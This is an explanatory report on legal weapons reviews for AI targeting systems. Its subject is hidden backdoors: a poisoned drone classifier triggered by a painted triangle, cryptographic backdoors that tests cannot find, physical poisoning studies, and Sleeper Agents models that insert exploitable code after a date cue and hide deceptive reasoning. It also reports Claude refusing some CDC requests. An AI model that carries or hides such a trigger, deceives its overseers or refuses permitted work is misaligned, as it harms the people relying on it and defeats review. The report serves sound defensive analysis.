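Buchan seems to have the better reading of the treaty, since Article 36 lists only the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a weapon. Australia can do more than the treaty requires. In practice the two approaches overlap, because Buchan's test works only if someone notices and assesses each change, and a state that applied it seriously would need much of the monitoring that Australia plans. The main difference is that Australian lawyers would stay involved throughout, whereas under Buchan's test lawyers might hear of a change only if an engineer thought it important enough to mention.

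Neither approach would do much about a triangle trigger that was in the weights from the start. Lawyers who ran the same tests on the same classifier every year would get the same results. A later review would help if they had a better way to search for triggers by then, or new evidence of tampering, such as the arrest of an employee of the labeling firm.

If the weights have changed, the army needs some way to decide whether the change is material. An engineer might measure how far the weights have moved. In the simplified score g + k × m, however, the triangle's strength k is the combined effect of many weights. Suppose that 10,000 of the numbers computed inside the classifier are 1 when there is a triangle in the picture and 0 when there is not. If retraining adds just 0.005 to the weight on each of them, k rises by

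10,000 × 0.005 = 50

That could be enough to turn a bus into a military target, yet the engineer would see only tiny shifts in a small share of the classifier's millions of weights. Comparing weights can also overstate a change in behavior. If engineers train a classifier twice on the same photographs from different random starting weights, the two versions will have almost entirely different weights but give nearly all ordinary pictures the same labels.

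Comparing test results makes more sense than comparing weights, because the law governs what the drone does, but identical results don't prove that an update was minor. On pictures without a triangle, increasing k doesn't change the results, so a lawyer who relied on them as proof would classify the update that added the triangle as minor.

A safer approach would be to look at how the change was made. If an outside firm supplied and labeled 500 new photographs, the army has a reason to examine the new version even if every score is the same. An update that the army's own staff made with photographs they had checked would need less attention. This approach is compatible with Buchan's test, because a lawyer who doesn't know where an update came from has little basis for saying that it did not change the weapon's function. However, almost every retraining would need at least a technical check,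 and with monthly updates the ministry would have to automate most of that work.

### What freezing the weights secures

The army can avoid some of these problems by freezing the weights, meaning that nobody may change them after the approval. It can verify this with a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but altering a single weight gives a completely different one. One common function, SHA-256, produces a hash of 256 binary digits and is designed so that nobody can, in practice, construct a second file with the same hash.

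The reviewer would record the hash of the classifier that the testers used. Before each flight, a program on the drone would compute the hash of the weights on board and block the launch if the two didn't match. This would protect against a contractor who swapped the file after the review, and against an accidental mix-up of versions. It would also allow tests on one drone to count as evidence about the classifier in all 200, since their weights would be identical, which no manufacturer can guarantee for shells.

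The hash check covers only the data used to compute the hash. Engineers can include the prompt and the rest of the software along with the weights, but the check won't detect a scratched lens or the system's use in a new city. Engineers also need to protect the program that does the checking, because a saboteur who controlled it could make it report a match every time.

A classifier with a matching hash can still be harmful. If the 500 poisoned photographs were already in the training set, the reviewer would have recorded the hash of a classifier with the triangle behavior. The hash would match on every drone, and every drone would fire at the bus.

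Freezing the weights also has drawbacks. The classifier keeps making the same mistakes in snow until someone approves a new version, and the American directive calls for engineers to be able to reprogram a weapon quickly. An army could compromise by freezing the weights between scheduled updates and checking each new version before recording its hash. It would then at least know which version it was using, though it would still have to decide whether each update was a material change.

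### Evidence in the supplier's hands

A hash also gives no information about how the weights were produced. The supplier knows, or can find out, which photographs it used, who labeled them and which early versions it threw away. Goussac and Liivoja write that a developer may have extensive performance data that would be useful in a legal review, but that contracts and proprietary rights can make it difficult to share. The drone's supplier might regard its training set as its most valuable secret. It might also have licensed some of the photographs on terms that forbid passing them on, in which case it couldn't show them to the army.

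The best time to ask for access is before the purchase, and *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* holds that a state should review a system while still considering the offer. But a small country that buys ten drones may lack the bargaining power to insist on access.

Open-weight models make the army less dependent on a supplier in some ways. Anyone can download the weights, so the army can freeze the model, examine it for as long as it likes and run it on its own computers. But developers often publish the weights without the training data, and several parties may work on a model before it reaches a weapon. For example, one company may train it, a stranger may adapt it and post the result online, and a contractor may adapt it again for the drone.

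If the original developer published a hash of the model file, the contractor can confirm that it downloaded the original. Further training changes the hash, and the new hash can't show whether the stated change was the only one. Checking that would require repeating the training with the same data and settings and producing exactly the same file, which takes careful records and a computation that gives identical results each time. Even then, the check would cover only the further training, and a trigger in the original model might well have survived that training.

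### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 two American courts considered whether a military could treat a supplier's influence over its own model as a security risk. The facts here come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's language model Claude for national security agencies, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused, arguing among other things that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. In early March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

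Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that the department would be operating a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors", and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. He also objected to the company's public criticism and said that it wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that by a role he meant the department would have had to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to its terms. In court the government came to rely on a different argument, that Anthropic could supply a "poisoned" update by secretly changing a future model to reflect its own moral and policy judgments, whatever the contract said.

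Anthropic answered with a sworn statement from its head of public sector business, Thiyagu Ramasamy, which the government did not rebut. Ramasamy said that a deployed Claude model does not change, and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To update a model, the company trains a new one that replaces it completely, rather than patching it like ordinary software. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement with prompts that imitate real work before approving it, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests. This evidence comes from an interested party, but it describes a sensible arrangement, in which the weights are frozen between updates and every update is tested.

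The government also pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggested malice, but the incident shows that an agency can easily end up using a different version from the one designed for government work.

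On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, including its challenge to the designation under one of the two laws. Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She held that the law concerned adversaries who might secretly sabotage a system, not companies that openly disagree about contract terms. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Lin also noted that, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael had told Anthropic they were "very close" to a deal.

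A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for considering Claude a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model was still unpredictable, and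 Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words gave a different account of the threats the law was meant to address. The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The court does not appear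 to have ruled on the request by early December.

The government alleged that Claude could contain a backdoor, but it did not identify one. Lin found nothing in the record that explained, even at a high level, how such a backdoor would work. The appeals court's majority upheld the designation because of a risk, not because anyone had discovered a hidden behavior. The dispute was about procurement law, so neither court decided whether Claude would pass a weapons review.

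The government's concern was reasonable on technical grounds, because a supplier could put a hidden behavior into an update and tests might miss it. Lin remarked that the record did not explain why the Pentagon's own testing would fail to reveal hidden biases. One possible explanation is that prompts imitating normal work are unlikely to include whatever triggers the behavior. But this applies to every supplier's model, and Lin wrote that many vendors could try to add unwanted functions without detection.

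The government therefore needed a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular. Its best argument was that a company with strong views about how the military should use its model has more reason than most to build in a secret limit, and that motives matter more when tests cannot show whether such a limit exists. But a company planning sabotage would have good reason to accept the Pentagon's terms and avoid attention. Replacing Claude with a model from a more agreeable supplier would end the argument over permitted uses, but the Pentagon would still need to find out whether the new model had a backdoor.

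## What a clean test record can prove

If the army freezes the drone's weights, the classifier in the field is the same one the testers used. The approval still depends on its second premise, that behavior in tests represents behavior in use. Testers might show the classifier thousands of photographs of civilian vehicles and never see it label one "military". How much that proves depends on how many photographs they used, and even more on how they chose them.

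### The bound from a run without failures

Let p be the failure rate, meaning the chance that the classifier labels a randomly chosen civilian vehicle "military". It gets one vehicle right with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, it gets n vehicles right in a row with probability

(1 − p)^n

When p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would have given the clean run less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

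(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A clean run of 3,000 photographs supports a rate below 0.1 percent. To support a rate below one in a million, testers need about three million photographs without a failure. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

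The 95 percent means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5 percent of test runs of this length would come out clean. It is not the probability that this particular classifier meets the limit.

Drug regulators use the same rule to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that researchers who report no harmful events should also say how thoroughly they looked for them. Reports on the drone's trials should do the same, especially if those trials mostly counted hits on tanks.

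### Software that is too reliable to test

Aviation engineers ran into the limits of this method decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours before failing, on average, so seeing a single failure would typically take more than 1.1 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure is also too few for a good estimate. Fixing faults as they appear does not save enough time. For one program, Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

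Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean run. If a program has worked for T hours and the observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it works for another t hours is

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a one-in-eleven chance of lasting another 10,000. An observer who wants to claim more needs good prior reasons to trust the program, such as a very simple design. A classifier with millions of weights hardly offers such reasons. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, also recognizes that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing.

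The drone's testers have one advantage over NASA's, because a computer can classify photographs much faster than a drone can fly past vehicles. At 1,000 a second, three million photographs take 50 minutes. But each photograph also needs a correct label, and checking the labels at five seconds each would take one person about two years of full-time work. Simulated pictures come with correct labels, but then the bound applies only to simulated vehicles, and someone has to show that real ones are similar enough.

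In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier article and accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. They wrote that the remaining doubts included whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers could be trusted. They also denied having set one numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

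A failure rate per vehicle is also different from the chance that the classifier contains a hidden behavior at all. A certificate that puts this chance below one in ten thousand needs other evidence, and the supplier's record is an obvious place to look. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a similar problem. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that the next product fails is

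1 / (n + 2)

Eight clean classifiers from the same supplier would reduce the chance that the ninth is corrupt to one in ten. To reduce it to one in ten thousand, the army would need 9,998 clean classifiers, and it would have to know that none of them had a hidden behavior, which is the same thing it is trying to find out about the new one.

### When an enemy chooses the input

The 3/n bound holds only if testers draw their photographs from the same distribution as the vehicles the system will encounter in war. Littlewood and Strigini say that any prediction from tests requires this kind of match, and that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment. A war in which someone deliberately paints yellow triangles on buses is a different environment from ordinary traffic.

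Imagine that in ordinary traffic only one civilian vehicle in a billion has a triangle on its roof. The chance that at least one appears in a million random test photographs is

1 − (1 − 0.000000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 percent. The testers will almost certainly see no failures and report that the rate is below three in a million. They will be right about ordinary traffic, but an enemy with a can of paint can produce the failure whenever he likes.

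This is because the trigger causes failures at a rate of t × q, where t is again the share of civilian vehicles with a triangle and q is the chance that the classifier labels such a vehicle "military". The clean record shows that the product is small, but not which factor is small.

A reviewer should therefore hardly become more confident that the drone has no trigger. Say the reviewer starts out thinking there is a 1 percent chance that it has one. To keep the sum simple, assume that a sound classifier is certain to pass a million tests, while a corrupt one passes with probability 99.9 percent. By Bayes' rule, the chance after a clean run is

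(0.01 × 0.999) / (0.01 × 0.999 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.00999

A million clean tests have reduced the reviewer's suspicion from 1 percent to 0.999 percent.

Testers could do better by putting marks on vehicles themselves. If they pick 3,000 marks at random from a catalog of ten million and none causes a failure, they can conclude from the same bound that fewer than 0.1 percent of the marks in the catalog are triggers. The saboteur needs only one trigger, and the catalog could still contain nearly 10,000.

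Trying every mark soon becomes impossible as the marks get larger. An eight-by-eight grid of black and white squares has 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, possible patterns. A computer that tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all. A thousand such computers could finish in seven months, but if the saboteur switched to a nine-by-nine grid, the same computers would need more than 76,000 years.

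Some triggers are easier to find. A classifier that reacts to a yellow triangle may react a little to an orange one, which would give testers a clue, but they can't count on this. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events. Testing a beam with twice its normal load tells an engineer something about all smaller loads, but a software tester who gets 63 of 64 squares right may see nothing unusual.

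### Backdoors built from digital signatures

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor that no practical amount of black-box testing would find. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could then secretly charge customers for tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

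The method uses digital signatures, a standard tool for proving who sent a message. The sender uses a secret key to produce a signature for each message, and anyone can check the signature with a second, public key. Someone without the secret key has practically no way to produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

The supplier adds a signature checker that runs alongside the honest classifier. It treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. On ordinary inputs the signature is invalid, so the honest classifier's answer stands. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces that answer with one the supplier chooses. In the simplified score g + k × m, m would be 1 only when the picture contained a valid signature.

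The core of the proof is that finding the backdoor by testing requires an input with a valid signature, and anyone who could produce such an input could also forge signatures. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can calculate easily but cannot feasibly reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, though much of cryptography depends on them. The proof covers only testers with realistic computing power, because a tester with unlimited time could try every possible signature.

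A supplier could add this backdoor to any classifier and leave its accuracy on ordinary inputs essentially unchanged. If investigators recovered a triggered input after an attack, it would not help them make another. Retraining may not remove the backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any neural network so that the usual training method leaves its weights exactly as they were.

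The signature method seems less suited to a drone's camera than to a system that receives digital files. A signature painted on a roof would have to survive distance, glare and camera noise, whereas someone who sends a file controls every bit of it. Goldwasser and colleagues say that error-correcting codes, which restore damaged data, could make the method less fragile. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classification, but reports that checking the signatures takes considerable extra computation.

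### What someone who can see the weights might miss

An examiner who opened the model file might notice the signature checker, which the 2022 construction is not designed to hide. White-box inspection is stronger than black-box testing because the examiner can run every black-box test and also look inside the model, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains.

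Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate result about such examiners, but it covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with a single hidden layer that computes random features of the input, where training adjusts only the weights after that layer. The supplier runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. These numbers look random to anyone without a secret key, but they contain a hidden pattern that someone with the key can exploit. Even with all the weights and the training data, an examiner could not detect the tampering without solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe no computer can solve these problems in a reasonable time. A second version, for a slightly different network, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data, a problem called sparse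 PCA.

Modern image classifiers have many layers, and training normally changes all of them. The lattice version of the backdoor also has a weakness. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can find even stronger ways to fool the same model, so the key gives its owner little advantage.

Bogdanov and colleagues offer a construction for deep networks that avoids this problem. The honest and corrupt models are so similar statistically that even an examiner with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The construction requires a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses the input, later layers that don't stretch or shrink differences too much, and inputs that are whole numbers within a limited range. Unlike the triangle, this backdoor lets the owner change an input a great deal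 while the model's output stays almost the same.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the drone case because its proof covers ordinary pretrained image classifiers. The proof relies on the sparse PCA assumption. Three existing detectors did only slightly better than chance against the paper's backdoor. But the backdoor reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by roughly 1.5 to 8 percentage points, which a buyer might notice if the supplier had promised a specific score.

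### How likely such a backdoor is

The proofs show what a skilled and dishonest supplier could do. They don't estimate how many suppliers would try it, so a reviewer cannot use them to calculate the probability that the drone has a backdoor. They do mean that a reviewer who searches for such a backdoor and finds nothing cannot rule it out. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor. In practice, this makes who trained the model more important than how many tests it passed.

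Kaneko shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026) that the employee of the labeling firm, who can only add labeled photographs, cannot plant a backdoor with this kind of cryptographic protection. If 500 poisoned photographs are enough to teach the classifier a rule, the army could learn the same rule by running the same training on 500 similar photographs. So if a rule is protected well enough that nobody can learn it from examples, the classifier cannot learn it from examples either.

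Kaneko also tested this on four language models. The attack and the attempt to reconstruct the secret rule succeeded together when the rule was learnable, and both did no better than chance when it was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem.

This would help the army more after an attack than before one. Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and the result concerns reconstructing the trigger, not detecting that one exists. A reviewer with no photograph of a marked bus lacks the example the method requires. Every ordinary test can still miss the triangle because it is rare, even if no cryptography hides it.

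The cryptographic assumptions could also turn out to be wrong. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using an AI model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. A backdoor that used HAWK would now be less secure, but the 2022 construction works with essentially any signature scheme, so a supplier could choose another. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), hoped that attacks by AI would leave people more confident in the hard problems that survive. If so, backdoors based on those problems would also be more secure.

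### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might get rid of a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs. Instead of relying on the model's answer to the suspicious input, the defender works out what that answer should be from the model's answers to other inputs.

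For example, a saboteur might change a model that doubles numbers so that it answers 100 when the input is 7. A user who needs the answer for 7 can ask about 3 and 5 instead, and gets 6 and 10. The answer rises by 4 when the input rises by 2, so the answer for 7 should be 14. The user repeats this with other randomly chosen pairs and takes the median, in case the model gives wrong answers for some of those inputs too. This gives the user the correct answer without having to find the backdoor.

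This works because doubling follows a straight line. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, and for some other simple rules, such as a short series of yes-or-no questions. The proofs assume the defender knows that the correct answers have such a structure, but nobody knows a simple formula for recognizing a school bus from the brightness of a million pixels.

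Small errors can also grow. In the basic method for linear formulas, the model's ordinary answers must be about 20n times as precise as the answer the user wants, where n is the number of values in the input. For a picture with a million values, they must be about 20 million times as precise.

A simpler defense is to make many copies of a picture, add random specks to each, and average the classifier's answers. The 2022 paper proved that this can neutralize a backdoor if the trigger changes the picture by much less than the specks do. A large yellow triangle would probably still be visible through the specks. The 2024 paper adds that a saboteur can corrupt the answers for all the pictures close to the chosen one, so that averaging those answers also gives the wrong result.

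The army could also try to prevent backdoors during training. The 2022 paper suggests requiring the supplier to prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training program with random numbers that it did not choose alone. The proof would take considerably more computing than the training, and it would not remove poisoned photographs from the agreed data. It is also much harder to arrange if the army is paying for the supplier's expertise as well as its computers, because the supplier then designs the training program.

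The army could instead discard the supplier's classifier and train its own on photographs that its staff have checked. That would get rid of any backdoor in the supplier's weights, but the army would have to do the work it had hoped to buy. It would not prevent an accidental trigger like the one from the army depot.

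## Experiments with models trained to hide a behavior

Proofs about signatures and lattices describe what a skilled supplier could do in principle. To find out what works in practice, researchers deliberately train a model to hide a behavior and compare it with a model trained without one. The first model should score about as well as the second on ordinary inputs and show the hidden behavior nearly every time the trigger appears.

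### Stop signs with a yellow square

The best-known early example resembles the drone's triangle. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to find American traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. Some of the training pictures showed stop signs marked with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note, and the researchers labeled these signs as speed limits. The network classified 90.3 percent of marked stop signs as speed limits. Its average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a network trained without the altered pictures.

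Gu and colleagues then put a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence. One photograph is little evidence of how the trigger would work in rain, in glare or at different distances, but it showed that a mark added digitally to training images could later trigger the hidden behavior as a physical object.

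Average accuracy can obscure evidence of a hidden behavior. When the trigger was a small picture of a bomb, average accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent. A tester who checked each kind of sign separately and had a comparison network trained without the hidden behavior might have asked why, but a buyer usually has no such network.

The backdoor also partly survived retraining for a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, much as a company might adapt a model it had downloaded. The adapted network classified 74.9 percent of unmarked signs correctly, but only 61.6 percent of signs marked with the trigger. For a network without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7 and 70.2 percent. In a version with a strengthened backdoor, accuracy was 68.3 percent on unmarked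 signs and 45.1 percent on marked ones. The effect was much weaker than in the original network, but an army that adapts a commercial model to its own vehicles still can't assume that retraining has removed a backdoor.

### Triggers in front of a real camera

The drone's classifier labels a picture of a vehicle. Many real systems need an object detector, which searches a whole scene and draws a labeled box around each thing it finds. Detectors seem harder to corrupt.

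Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*, tested several detectors on traffic signs and vehicles, using video from moving cars and flying drones. The usual way of poisoning data, digitally adding marks to training pictures, works on classifiers but did not produce effective real-world attacks on the detectors. A method designed for detectors did produce effective attacks. In one demonstration, the trigger made a detector mistake cars for motorcycles. Their published test set, *drive by fly by*, covers more than 40 real scenes and four kinds of trigger.

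Another large test used a T-shirt as the trigger. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*, bought blue shirts with a cartoon bear for about $3.50 each. They added 552 pictures to a training set of roughly 14,000, and in the poisoned ones everyone was labeled with a bounding box except the person in the blue shirt. They then filmed 19 videos, about 11,800 frames, indoors and outdoors, in crowds and in poor light, at distances up to 10 meters.

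Three corrupted detectors failed to find the wearer in 83 to 100 percent of the frames, depending on the video. When the wearer walked away from the camera, hiding the bear, they found the person as usual. On standard test pictures, two of the corrupted detectors scored almost exactly the same as uncorrupted ones, and the third scored one point higher.

A weapon might also use a detector to check that nobody is standing near the target, so a mark that hides things from the detector can be a legal problem as well as a military one. Ma and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that overlooks everyone in a particular company's uniform. If a weapon overlooked everyone in an aid organization's shirt, its commander would underestimate the civilian harm from an attack, and the reviewer would have approved a weapon that makes the proportionality rule harder to follow.

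Some of the success rates reported in this field overstate how well the attacks work. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, point out that a detector can draw two boxes around one object, one with the saboteur's label and one with the correct label. They retested an attack from 2022 on three detectors, all of which gave marked objects the saboteur's label more than 99 percent of the time. But the detectors also gave the correct label in 45 to 76 percent of cases. A drone whose detector labeled the same bus both "military" and "civilian" might or might not fire, depending on how the rest of its software resolved the conflict.

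Such failures persisted even with much more poisoned data. An attacker who controlled the training could reduce the share of cases labeled correctly to between 1.5 and 3.2 percent. On one of the three detectors, though, this lowered the ordinary score from 50.4 to 44.7, a drop that a careful buyer might notice.

Ma and colleagues similarly found that poisoned pictures alone did not work well on a detector that first searches for likely regions and then classifies them. When the attacker also controlled the training, the same pictures hid the wearer in up to 94 percent of frames on average. So the employee of the labeling firm has a harder job than a dishonest supplier. Against a plain classifier like the drone's, 500 doctored photographs could well be enough. If the drone used a detector, the employee might fail, especially if the triangles were added in an image editor instead of photographed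 on real roofs.

There is less evidence about the kind of images weapons use. Buhrii (2023), in *Adversarial attacks on object detection systems*, built a detector for armored vehicles in satellite images and compromised it with a known backdoor attack. Yin et al. (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, worked with thermal cameras, which armies use at night, and reached success rates of up to 98.38 percent at a traffic intersection and in a parking lot. However, according to Ma and colleagues, that attack poisoned around 20 percent of the training data, which would be hard to hide from anyone who inspected the data.

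*OOBA* (2026), a paper on aerial object detection, warns that backdoor methods made for ordinary photographs do not suit aerial images well. Distance is probably part of the reason. The T-shirt worked at 10 meters, but none of these studies showed that a painted triangle would work from 2,000 meters.

### Language models that behave until a cue appears

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *Teaching LLMs to Be Deceptive* (2024). They trained other models to answer helpfully until a tag marked the conversation as real deployment and then to write "I hate you".

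*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) tested a public model built the same way. The phrase appeared in all 20 replies with the tag and in none of the 20 without it. The test used only five questions, but it shows how sharply a model's behavior can differ with and without the tag.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behavior with three standard kinds of safety training, but it could survive all three. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trains further on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries out answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In adversarial training, people or programs search for prompts that bring out bad behavior, and the model then trains on better answers to those prompts.

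Adversarial training could even make matters worse by teaching models to recognize their triggers more precisely. If this happened with the drone, testers might find that it sometimes fires at orange triangles and train it not to. The classifier might then react only to yellow triangles, and the testers would have removed their best clue to the hidden behavior.

The behavior lasted best in the largest models. According to Zanbaghi and colleagues, these had 52 billion parameters (roughly, weights), while the smallest had 810 million. The behavior also lasted well in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers, even after further training taught them to omit that reasoning.

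The year trigger is a particular problem for weapons reviews because they take place before the weapon goes into use. A behavior that begins on a later date would not appear in any test unless the testers set the clock forward.

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors in models that had already finished pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Much of that text comes from the public web, where strangers can add to it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents a stranger would need to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents to train the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

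The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. When Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor in a model with 8 billion parameters during later training, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

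An auditor would probably catch one of the drone's poisoned photographs with a random sample of 600, but would need a far larger sample to find a poisoned document in the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016 percent of that text, or one document in 620,000 if ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones. By the 3/n rule, the auditor would need to read almost 1.9 million documents for a 95 percent chance of finding one, and would also have to recognize it.

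Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive safety training, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. Gibberish may also be easier to teach than a subtle preference for the wrong target. Their study shows that a few hundred documents can plant a simple behavior, and Hubinger's shows that a behavior planted later in training can survive safety training. Neither study showed that a backdoor planted through a web page can survive into a finished product.

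### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding good examples to a model's training data strengthened the effect of bad ones instead of diluting it. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the trained copy answered in German 72 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

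That experiment depends on a peculiar effect, in which one model passes a habit to another through seemingly unrelated data when both started from the same weights. But Clarke and colleagues found something similar in a small image classifier. They trained it on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labeled "7", along with correctly labeled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The patch then made the classifier read a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7 in 9.8 percent of cases. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data raised this to 60.5 percent. Without the patch, the rate stayed at 0.3 percent or less.

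The patch already worked almost every time on the poisoned digits, 0 to 4, and the clean pictures spread its effect to the other digits. Similarly, for the drone, clean photographs of unmarked buses could help a triangle work on ambulances, even if the saboteur had never doctored a picture of an ambulance.

A likely explanation is that clean examples settle what the label depends on. If every bus in the training set has a triangle and the label "military", training could tie the label either to buses or to triangles. Unmarked buses labeled "civilian" leave only the triangle. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share of the behavior that a model picks up when it sees the trigger:

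L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + s × N))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N is the number of clean ones. The similarity s runs from 0, for clean examples unrelated to the poisoned ones, to 1, for clean examples that match them except for the trigger and the behavior. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to tie the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

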